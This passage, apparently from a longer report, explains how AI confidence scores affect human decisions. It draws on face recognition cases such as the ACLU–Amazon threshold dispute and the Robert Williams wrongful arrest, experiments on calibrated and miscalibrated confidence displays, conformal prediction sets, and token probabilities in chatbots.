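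Ten false matches is also an average, so one suspect may resemble 40 people in the database and another may resemble none. Raising the threshold does not remove every false match, because photographs of identical twins usually score as high as two photographs of the same person.

### The dispute over 80% and 99%

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software, Rekognition, to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At Amazon's default threshold of 80%, the software matched 28 members with an arrest photograph of somebody else, according to the ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

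This test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches amount to a rate of only about two in a million. Yet one member in 19 was falsely matched. Even software that is good at comparing two faces can produce this result. With ten million stored faces, the same rate would give about 21 false matches per search.

Nearly 40% of the falsely matched members were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than 2% of such tests. But the test doesn't show how much of the gap came from the software and how much from the database. If people of colour were over-represented in the arrest photographs, members of colour had more chances of resembling someone in them.

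Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) defended 80% as a default for general uses but recommended 99% for law enforcement. According to the timeline in ACLU (2018), Amazon had recommended 95% a day earlier, and an example it published with a sheriff's office in 2017 used 85%. According to GeekWire, Amazon also repeated the test with 850,000 faces and a 99% threshold, and reported no misidentifications.

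Amazon's rerun involved 34 times as many comparisons as the ACLU's test, so it is good evidence that a high threshold removes most false matches, at least with clear photographs. The ACLU's test shows what happens when a customer leaves the default threshold unchanged. Neither test shows how many correct matches a 99% threshold would hide.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, did not use a threshold at all, so the disputed choice between 80% and 99% made no difference to its officers. The office told Gizmodo that it treated the results as leads and that its investigators could not take enforcement action on a lead alone. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that the system returned the five closest faces however low their scores were. Futurism, citing the *Washington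 Post*, reports that the officers never saw the scores.

AWS has since suspended police use of its face matching in criminal investigations, but other companies still supply police with such software.

### The case for a list without a threshold

The sheriff's office had a reasonable argument against a 99% threshold, since one of its presentations showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which that threshold would have hidden. NIST (2019) reported that in at least 5% of images the right person often comes first on the list but with a score so weak that only human judgement can separate true matches from false ones. NIST considers lists without a threshold appropriate for investigations after a crime, provided that people review the candidates.

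Suppose half of all suspects are in the database, and the software lists a suspect who is in it among the top five candidates 90% of the time. The list then has a 45% chance of containing the suspect, so each candidate has, on average, a 9% chance of being the suspect. Such a list is a great help to a detective with ten million faces to search and no other clue. Amazon made the same point when it defended the sheriff's office for being "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads".

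It also means that 91% of the people on these lists are innocent of the crime. Such a lead justifies checking where someone was that day, but it is far too weak to justify an arrest. The detective cannot work out the real percentage, because nobody knows beforehand whether the suspect is in the database.

### What a poor photograph does

A face photograph's quality value predicts how well it will work in a comparison. The software that produces the value may also name the defect, such as blur or a turned head. NIST tests this kind of software separately from face recognition.

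Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which face recognition should work. It covers light, blur, resolution, expression and anything that hides part of the face, and requires the person to face the camera to within about five degrees. The best software now often succeeds far outside that range. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to those of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They found it from photographs of him in shadow and in full profile. When he searched with another photograph, his portrait did not appear among the top 50 candidates.

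Poor photographs mainly cause misses. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches mostly occur because two people look alike, which happens even in pristine images. But Grother also shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a photograph of a different person, and that both false matches and misses increase as the head turns away. A poor probe photograph can therefore lower the suspect's score and raise a stranger's, and without a threshold the stranger may appear at the top of the list.

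A minimum quality value would help with this problem, as it does in eye screening, but it would not help with lookalikes in sharp photographs. Rejecting a poor picture is also a bigger drawback here, because police usually cannot get a better one. A sensible compromise for a doubtful probe image would be to allow the search but require stronger evidence before anyone acts on the result.

### Error rates and differences between groups

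The best software is very accurate on good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's software missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database when set to give a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for people who were not. To keep false alarms that rare with ten million faces, an algorithm that compares them one by one needs a false match rate of about one in ten billion. The rate of one in a million used above is therefore much higher than that of the best current software.

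The French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims first place in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one with 12 million people, and says it has cut errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. These claims come from a seller and concern official portraits and border photographs, not images from shop cameras. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that modern systems are highly accurate and that the weakest algorithms NIST tests are less likely to reach customers. Grother accepts that a search should always succeed, but only if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the probe is unaltered and of adequate quality.

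Some algorithms still produce far more false alarms for some groups than for others. In one example from a NIST search test with about 350,000 people in the database, there were about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for eastern European women. In another, there were about 19 times as many for West African women. Elsewhere in the same results, the difference is at most threefold.

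The make-up of the database does not fully explain these gaps. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, far short of the factor of 200. It held fewer than half as many West African women as eastern European women. If nearly all false matches occur within a person's own group, a stored West African face was about 50 times as likely to cause a false alarm as an eastern European one, so the factor of 19 understates the difference. NIST warns that the false-alarm rates apply only to this database.

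False match rates also differ between demographic groups when an algorithm compares two faces. At the same threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of eastern European men aged 20 to 35, but one in 1,550 pairs of West African men of that age. NIST (2019) found that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a police force can choose one that is both. The force needs the figures for its own algorithm, because an industry average is a poor guide to one product.

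### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police had two blurry surveillance photographs, according to Metro Times. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that a search of the state's database led to the driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills.

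The Michigan State Police sent Detroit a report that showed a still from the shop beside the licence photograph. A warning in capital letters stated that the document was not a positive identification, only an investigative lead, and not probable cause for an arrest. (Probable cause is the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest.)

A detective put Williams's photograph in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. She picked him out, and the detective applied for an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts. It also alleged that Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

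Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours. The software had picked Williams because he looked like the man in the video, and the contractor had then picked him from the lineup for the same reason. The lineup had added almost no evidence, because two checks that both measure resemblance tend to make the same mistake.

### The 2024 settlement

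Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), he had at first wanted only an apology and better policies. The terms appear in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and they would have stopped the case at several points:

| Stage | Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
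|---|---|---|
| Crime | Shoplifting | Searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| Probe image | Blurry stills | An examiner describes the quality and rejects unsuitable images |
| Lineup | Witness who had seen only the video | Eyewitnesses only, and only if other reliable evidence already points to the suspect |
| Arrest | Lead plus lineup | Further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers |

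A second examiner and a supervisor must also confirm each lead, a check similar to the two-person rule in the EU's AI Act. But all three may be looking at the same two photographs, so the same resemblance could mislead them all.

Each lead report must carry a longer warning that the result is not a positive identification, that poor images raise the error rate, and that any result is false if the suspect is not in the database. Examiners must also list the probe image's defects, such as low light or a partly hidden face, and any changes they made to it. These details are more useful than the general warning because they help the detective judge how far to trust that particular lead.

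The report must also give the number and dates of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database holds six recent photographs of a man and only one resembles the suspect, the other five are evidence that he is the wrong man. A detective who saw only the best match would miss that evidence.

The form has no field for the similarity score. Leaving it out prevents detectives from reading "95" as a 95% chance, but it also hides the difference between a strong match and a weak one. The form could instead give a frequency and say which searches it applies to, as in "When we search this database for people who are not in it, the top candidate scores this high in 30 of 100 searches." Detroit would need to run such searches with surveillance images to get this figure.

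The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and Detroit may not weaken the new protections before then. The police also had to audit arrests that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023 and notify the prosecutor of any that lacked independent evidence. Under the new policy, breaking the rules on face recognition is major misconduct, punishable by dismissal.

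### Does the label "investigative lead" prevent the error?

The label did not protect Williams, whose report carried it in capital letters, or Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking in 2023. A face recognition search had produced her name, and the victim then picked her photograph from a lineup. She was detained for 11 hours although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

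The Federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as of March 2026. That is few compared with the thousands of searches that US police run, and nobody knows how many leads helped to solve a crime. The count is also a minimum, because it includes only cases where someone discovered both the mistake and face recognition's role in it.

In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face recognition matches without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these departments' own policies required officers to corroborate such leads.

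The label fails partly because it says the lead is not enough without saying what would be. A detective who adds a lineup may sincerely believe he has corroborated the lead. Detroit's new rule fixes this by stating that a lead and a lineup together do not justify an arrest.

The label also comes with a name and a face, which are hard to ignore. Marc Brown, a public defender in Oregon, described the effect on an investigator: "You've already been told that this is the one." This is automation bias, and a reviewer who compares the same two photographs again will have difficulty correcting it. Amazon recommends human review but also cites NIST research that software can outperform people at recognising faces. If that is right, the reviewer will often miss the software's mistakes.

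Evidence that does not depend on facial resemblance works better, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint, a work record or the suspect's height. Detroit's form has boxes for DNA, fingerprints, phone and social media records and witness statements, but none for facts that point away from the suspect, such as the one visible in the video in Woodruff's case.

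## Experiments on calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores

Since 2020, several teams have tested how confidence values affect people's decisions by giving similar people the same task and the same AI outputs and changing only the confidence value. Such experiments can address a kind of question that the arrest of Robert Williams leaves open, such as whether the detective would have acted differently if the report had carried a well-explained score. Most participants were volunteers recruited online, who had time to think about each case, unlike the pilots and drivers in the simulator studies.

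### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of the person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many in ten people with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 cases, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. They gave their own prediction first, then received information from the AI and chose whose prediction to use. Half saw a well-calibrated confidence value, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

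Participants who saw the AI's confidence value switched to its prediction much more often when confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern held even when participants had to hand over a case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

Yet the final predictions were no more accurate with the confidence value than without it. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cases difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. Participants were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, so when they rejected a doubtful prediction, they usually replaced it with a worse one.

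An invented example with the same averages shows why this matters. Suppose the AI has high confidence in half of the cases and low confidence in the other half:

| Share correct | AI's confidence high | AI's confidence low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Person with the same weak spots | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Person with different weak spots | 60% | 70% | 65% |

Both people get equally good confidence values, and both follow the AI when its confidence is high and their own judgement when it is low. The first person is right in 72.5% of cases, which is worse than always following the AI. The second is right in 80%, which is better than either the person or the AI alone, because only the second person has information that the model lacks.

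Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants such an advantage. They trained a second model without marital status and told these participants what it lacked, but this made no significant difference to how much they trusted the AI. Marital status added very little, since the second model was still 83% accurate in tests, compared with 84% for the full one. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had better evidence, because they could feel how the aircraft responded. The income experiment also had only nine participants in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

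### Labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested misleading confidence scores as well as good ones. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" giving the advice was a script that answered ten of the 20 puzzles correctly. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

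Fregosi and colleagues call confidence calibrated when right advice has high confidence or wrong advice has low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated confidence, seven had miscalibrated confidence (right advice with low confidence or wrong advice with high confidence), and five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers on the calibrated puzzles, but only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

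The labels influenced both kinds of mistake, but low confidence in correct advice did much more damage than high confidence in wrong advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured under-reliance as the ratio of how often people rejected correct advice that would have fixed their answer to how often they accepted it, so a value above 1 means they rejected it more often. The ratio was 0.54 for calibrated advice and 6.29 for miscalibrated advice. Their matching measure of over-reliance, which covers people who began with the right answer and then received wrong advice, rose from 0.14 to 0.46. It stayed below 1, which means most of these people kept their own answer even when the wrong advice came with high confidence.

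When the labels were calibrated, high-confidence outputs were always right and low-confidence outputs always wrong, a much cleaner split than ordinary calibrated systems achieve. The miscalibrated labels were exactly backwards, which is also rare. Even the poorly calibrated turbine system was right more often when its confidence was higher. The gap between 20 points and 2 therefore probably exaggerates what a buyer would gain by correcting a typical system. Some of the gap may also come from the puzzles themselves, because all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order.

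Participants rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. The average was 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low confidence, but calibration made little difference (2.21 against 2.09). If a company asks its operators whether they like a confidence display, their answers may therefore depend mostly on how high the values are.

### Telling people that the scores are off

A milder and more realistic fault is a score that is ten percentage points too high or too low on average. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024; since revised under another title) tested this with 126 people, who had to decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its average confidence was 60% in the first group, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Participants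 did ten practice tasks without feedback and then 30 more.

Only 12 of the 42 people who used the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 who used the overconfident one noticed that its confidence was miscalibrated. Most thought it was about right. Participants adopted the AI's advice 40% of the time when it was underconfident, 57% when it was well calibrated and 70% when it was overconfident. Both underconfidence and overconfidence reduced the benefit of the advice.

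In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also told them after each of the ten practice tasks whether the AI had been right, and gave its overall accuracy at the end of practice. Many more people then recognised the fault, but their decisions hardly improved:

| Average confidence | Noticed the fault, without help | Noticed it, with help | Gain in accuracy, without help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
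|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 of 42 | 32 of 42 | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | No fault | No fault | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 11 of 42 | 31 of 42 | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The differences in accuracy between the two experiments were not statistically significant. In the overconfident group, the help reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Participants who learned that the score was too high also lost trust in the AI's answers, even though the answers were as accurate as before.

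The wording of the notice may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The gap in that example is 20 points, but the real gap was ten, so anyone who took the example literally would have corrected twice as much as necessary. A notice such as "Of 100 answers marked 80%, about 70 are right" would have shown how large a correction to make, but Li and colleagues did not test one. They regard better calibration as the solution and warnings as a stopgap. This seems right, because a developer who knows the scores well enough to warn about them can usually correct them before operators see them.

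Results from the well-calibrated groups also support Zhang's explanation. People without AI recognised 65.1% of the cities on average. If participants started near that level, a gain of 11.9 points would have taken them to about 77%, above the AI's 70%. Someone who has walked around Chicago may recognise a street that the AI gets wrong.

### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can learn to correct a misleading score themselves if they quickly find out whether each output was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants had to judge whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the confidence value was the only useful clue. The AI was right half of the time. Each participant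 did 50 trials with one of four kinds of score:

| Score | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant a likely error) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as those with standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44% of the people who had them were still at most 60% accurate in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. These participants had mostly stopped paying attention to the confidence value instead of learning to read it backwards.

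Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person trusts the AI whatever its confidence. Confidence sensitivity, w, is how strongly the person's trust rises or falls with the displayed value. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the chance that the person gives the AI of being right, then

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value. If b is lower, every score seems less reliable. If w is 0, the person ignores the score, and if w is negative, they treat a higher score as a sign of lower reliability.

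Participants began with an average b of about 0.60 and w of about 0.69. After 50 trials with overconfident scores, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. Putting these averages into the equation gives the following picture, with the AI's true accuracy calculated from the way Li and Steyvers generated the scores:

| Displayed confidence | Believed accuracy at the start | Believed accuracy after 50 trials | True accuracy |
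|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |

Participants learned that a score of 60% from this AI was a bad sign and 80% a good one, rather than subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

After each trial, the model compares the result g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the person's expectation v. It then adjusts both quantities, using a separate learning rate for each:

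new b = b + (rate for b) × (g − v)

new w = w + (rate for w) × (g − v) × log[c / (1 − c)]

Suppose a new participant sees a confidence score of 80% and thinks the AI has an 83% chance of being right, but it is wrong. The error is −0.83. In the overconfident condition, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and 0.05 for sensitivity (w). Baseline trust therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.22, while sensitivity barely changes. The next time the participant sees 80%, they think the AI has about a 75% chance of being right. The model correctly predicted 75% of participants' individual judgements.

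This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that help failed to improve decisions. Participants in that study got feedback on only ten tasks, in which the AI made three errors. Li and Steyvers' participants saw about 25 errors in 50 trials, and were still doing badly after the first ten. The dots experiment also had scores that separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and its participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

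Few operators get feedback this good. A ship's officer may find out within minutes whether an object marked "buoy" really is a buoy, but a nurse who screens eyes may never hear what the specialist found, and a detective may wait months to learn that a lead was false. When errors are rare, operators learn slowly even from immediate feedback. If a system is right 98% of the time, an operator has to check about 1,250 outputs to see 25 errors, and a model update may change the pattern of errors before then.

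Feedback can also be one-sided. If the turbine engineer sends a climber only to blades marked as damaged, the climber will find false alarms but no missed cracks. The company could correct this by also inspecting a small random sample of the blades marked undamaged.

### Adjusting the figure to suit the reader

A different approach changes the number so that readers respond to it as they should. It relies on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risks, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. The theory describes this with a weighting function:

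felt probability = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) set γ to 0.71, a value fitted to people in the United States. At that value, 90% feels like 79% and 10% feels like 17%. The display would have to show about 91% for a reader to feel 80%.

Nizri and colleagues showed different groups uncalibrated, calibrated or adjusted probabilities, using rain forecasts with 150 people and loan applications with 175. Each participant saw 20 cases and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Calibration alone cut the expected calibration error for rain from 0.089 to 0.008 but made almost no difference to how closely decisions followed the predictions. Decisions followed the predictions most closely when the probabilities were both calibrated and adjusted. Participants' stated trust was about the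 same in all these groups.

The study measured how closely people followed predictions, not whether they made good decisions. The adjusted display also shows a figure that its developers know to be inaccurate. In the turbine example, the cost rule required 87.5% confidence before the engineer could act without review. An output with a true probability of 80% would appear as 91% and skip the review. An operator who learned from experience that "91%" meant 80% would correct the figure again, and the adjustment would have no effect.

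The adjustment also assumes that everyone misreads probabilities in the same way. Under the weighting function, 80% feels like 68%, but Li and Steyvers' participants began by reading 80% from an AI as about 83%. Raising the figure would have made those people overconfident. The approximate formula Nizri and colleagues used to reverse the weighting function also adds error. It is off by less than one point on average, but it turns 80% into 94% and 95% into slightly more than 100%.

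A 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which both Fregosi's and Nizri's teams discuss, found that exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues reply that this may work as a nudge in simple settings but could increase both over-reliance and under-reliance where mistakes have serious consequences. Li and colleagues add that a company could exaggerate confidence to push people into choices that harm them. Operators who have to justify their decisions should see the unexaggerated value. A designer who wants them to give more weight to a score of 80% can reword it, for instance as "wrong in about 20 of 100 similar cases".

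### Percentages, words, colours and frequencies

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared formats for showing an AI's confidence. Fifty people with no medical training judged 15 images of skin marks as cancer or benign, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. One group saw no confidence value, while the other three saw the raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated value as a frequency. Only the frequency group was more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher.

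The frequency text was hard to read. For a confidence of 72%, participants read that out of 100 similar samples, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. A hurried reader could take away 72%, 51% or 71% (51 out of 72). A sentence with only one proportion would be clearer. The result is encouraging given how awkward the text was, and Zhang's participants, who also saw frequencies, adjusted their trust in the same way. But Cao and colleagues had only about a dozen people per group, so the finding needs repeating.

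The participants had different weak spots from the AI. They were initially right about only 53% of the images, compared with 80% for the AI, but they were very cautious about cancer. In one case, the AI called a cancer benign with a raw confidence of 94%, while 86% of participants had initially got it right. With the AI's suggestions, participants' average accuracy rose to 67%, still below that of the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse after seeing its suggestion than before.

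Words are easier to read than numbers but vaguer. Fregosi and colleagues chose the labels high, medium and low partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. They did not compare labels with numbers, so their experiment is not evidence that words work better. Labels also hide detail that an operator may need. If "high" starts at 80% and the cost rule requires 87.5%, the engineer cannot tell which outputs labelled "high" need review. The label could include a frequency, as in "high: right in about 9 of 10 cases". Colours have the same drawback, although Colley's participants found them the clearest way to show uncertainty in videos of automated driving.

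A display can show the probability of every possible answer instead of just one value. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with two kinds of problem in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In five groups, 100 people solved visual puzzles by finding a missing panel. In four other groups, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of every ten problems.

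| Participants' accuracy | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer only | Between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation written by a language model | Between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, the AI's answer accounted for most of the improvement, and nothing added to it made a significant difference. On the LSAT questions, the written explanation clearly helped the most, and the probabilities did not help. This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument against the question but cannot check a description of a visual pattern in the same way. In a smaller study of 27 people by the same team, explanations of visual puzzles made participants more confident without making them more accurate.

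Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a minimum threshold with deferral would have performed. Software would have accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and used the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when participants saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. Those participants accepted 75.8% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones. With the threshold, these figures would have been 95.0% and 31.2%. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, so overall accuracy would have been 0.6 × 95.0% + 0.4 × 31.2%, or 69.5%. But they made this calculation after the experiment, and a threshold should be tested on new cases before anyone relies on it.

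### Sets of possible answers

A display can also list every answer that remains plausible, such as "crack or erosion". Conformal prediction produces such lists with a guaranteed success rate. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Developers can add it to an existing model without retraining the model.

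Take the turbine system again, and suppose the company wants the set to contain the right label at least 80% of the time. In the simplest version of the method, the developer follows four steps:

1. Take nine photographs that the model has not seen in training and whose true labels inspectors know.
2. Note the confidence value the model gives to the true label of each, whether or not that label came first. Suppose these values, from highest to lowest, are 92%, 88%, 81%, 75%, 66%, 52%, 41%, 23% and 8%.
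3. Take the eighth value, 23%, as the cut-off.
4. For each new photograph, show every label with a value of at least 23%.

If the model gives a new photograph 48% for crack, 30% for erosion, 14% for lightning damage and 8% for no damage, the engineer sees "crack or erosion". If it gives another photograph 91% for crack, the engineer sees only "crack". A larger set of labels indicates greater uncertainty.

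The new photograph and the other nine give ten confidence values for true labels. If the new photograph comes from the same mix as the other nine, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, it is at or above the cut-off, so the set has an 80% chance of containing the true label. Statisticians call this 80% "coverage", which is different from the share of cases in which a system gives an output. This guarantee holds even if the confidence values are badly calibrated. With only nine photographs, the actual rate would depend heavily on which nine the developer picked, so a real system needs hundreds.

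The guarantee's weak point is that it depends on all the photographs coming from the same mix. Formally, the data must be exchangeable, which *Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) explains as meaning that their order carries no information. Fog or a new camera breaks this condition and also undermines temperature scaling. As Aaron Roth warned, the guarantee is also an average, so it can hide complete failure for a small group of cases.

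The best evidence that sets help people comes from a pre-registered randomised trial. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee. This suggests that varying the size of the set helps, but it does not show that a set is better than one answer with a confidence value.

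Some systems require the person to choose from the set. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites work by Straitouri and colleagues in which this strict rule led to better results than letting experts choose an answer outside the set. The rule stops people from picking answers that are almost certainly wrong, but it also prevents them from correcting the model when the set is wrong. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes research on this danger. With an 80% guarantee, up to one set in five may lack the right answer. If an engineer would have been right about 65% of those photographs, the strict rule would cause errors in up to 13% of all cases, which is hard to accept where the operator is supposed to be the last safeguard.

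A set also doesn't show which of its answers is most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a set is therefore not well defined. An engineer who sees "crack or erosion" cannot apply the cost rule, which needs a probability. The set is still enough if both kinds of damage call for a climber, but if it is "crack or no damage", the engineer also needs the probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) similarly argues that sets have had limited practical impact because people need help with the decision, and a prediction is only one step towards it.

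### Why the results differ

Some results appear to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared a good score with no score and found no gain in accuracy. Fregosi's and Li's teams compared good scores with bad ones and found large differences, but neither included a group without scores. All three results can be true, because a bad score may do harm even where a good one adds little to the AI's answer.

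The studies also used different measures. Nizri and colleagues found that calibration had little effect, while Li and colleagues found that an average error of ten points cut the benefit of the AI's advice by about 40%. Nizri's team measured the correlation between predictions and decisions, which stays the same if every decision shifts by the same amount. It therefore might not show the general rise or fall in reliance that Li's team observed.

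Trained operators may respond differently from these volunteers. They should benefit more in one respect, because their experience and access to other instruments give them knowledge that the model lacks. But experience may also make them more reluctant to accept correct advice. In Cohen's study of 27 people, each additional point of a participant's confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of accepting conflicting advice from the AI by about 42%. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but the grid expert in Fallon's study was no better at spotting the classifier's errors when he was more confident.

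The AI in the experiments was also wrong unusually often, in 20% to 50% of cases, so participants who got feedback were frequently reminded to be careful. An operator whose system fails once in 200 outputs may have stopped looking at the confidence value by the time an error occurs. Participants also had only one task at a time and little to lose. Zhang's participants earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, whereas an engineer who wrongly stops a turbine has to explain the lost output to a manager.

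A company can reduce this uncertainty by testing the display on its own operators with past cases whose outcomes it knows. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) describes a suitable design, in which one group gets no AI output, one gets only the prediction, and one gets both the prediction and its uncertainty. The company should include the system's errors at close to their real rate. At one error in 200, each operator would have to judge 2,000 cases to encounter ten errors, so it would be more practical to spread that many cases over several months of normal shifts.

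## Chatbots: estimating confidence, declining to answer and telling the user

Most of the AI systems in these experiments chose from a short list of possible answers, which makes it easy to attach a confidence value to each one. A chatbot writes free text. Suppose the turbine engineer asks a chatbot when a certain turbine shuts down in high wind, and gets this reply:

> This model shuts down at 25 m/s, measured as a ten-minute average. It restarts automatically once the wind falls below 22 m/s.

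The reply makes at least four claims: the shutdown speed, the averaging period, the automatic restart and the restart speed. If each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 66% (0.9⁴). A display could show either figure, but the engineer still would not know which claim to doubt. A claim can also be partly right, for instance if the turbine shuts down at 25 m/s on average but at a different speed in gusts. A fluent answer therefore has no single natural confidence value, and developers have to decide what the figure should describe before they can estimate it.

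### Token probabilities

The language model behind a chatbot calculates probabilities only for words. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that exact wording.

The probability that a model gives to the wording of a reply can be far from the probability that the reply is true. Suppose the model gives "25 m/s" a probability of 30%, "90 km/h" 20% and "25 metres per second" 20%. All three mean the same speed, so the model gives that speed a probability of 70%, although no single wording exceeds 30%. The probability also falls as a reply gets longer. If each of the 20 tokens in a sentence has a probability of 95%, the whole sentence has a probability of 36%, even if everything in it is true.

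Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided both problems by restricting what the model could write. For multiple-choice questions, they compared only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For short free-text answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of those two words:

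confidence = P("true") / [P("true") + P("false")]

If "true" has a probability of 60% and "false" 15%, the confidence is 60/75, or 80%. In a test on trivia questions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but many wrong answers still scored higher than right ones.

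The method needs access to the token probabilities, which chatbots do not usually show their users.

### Asking the model for a figure

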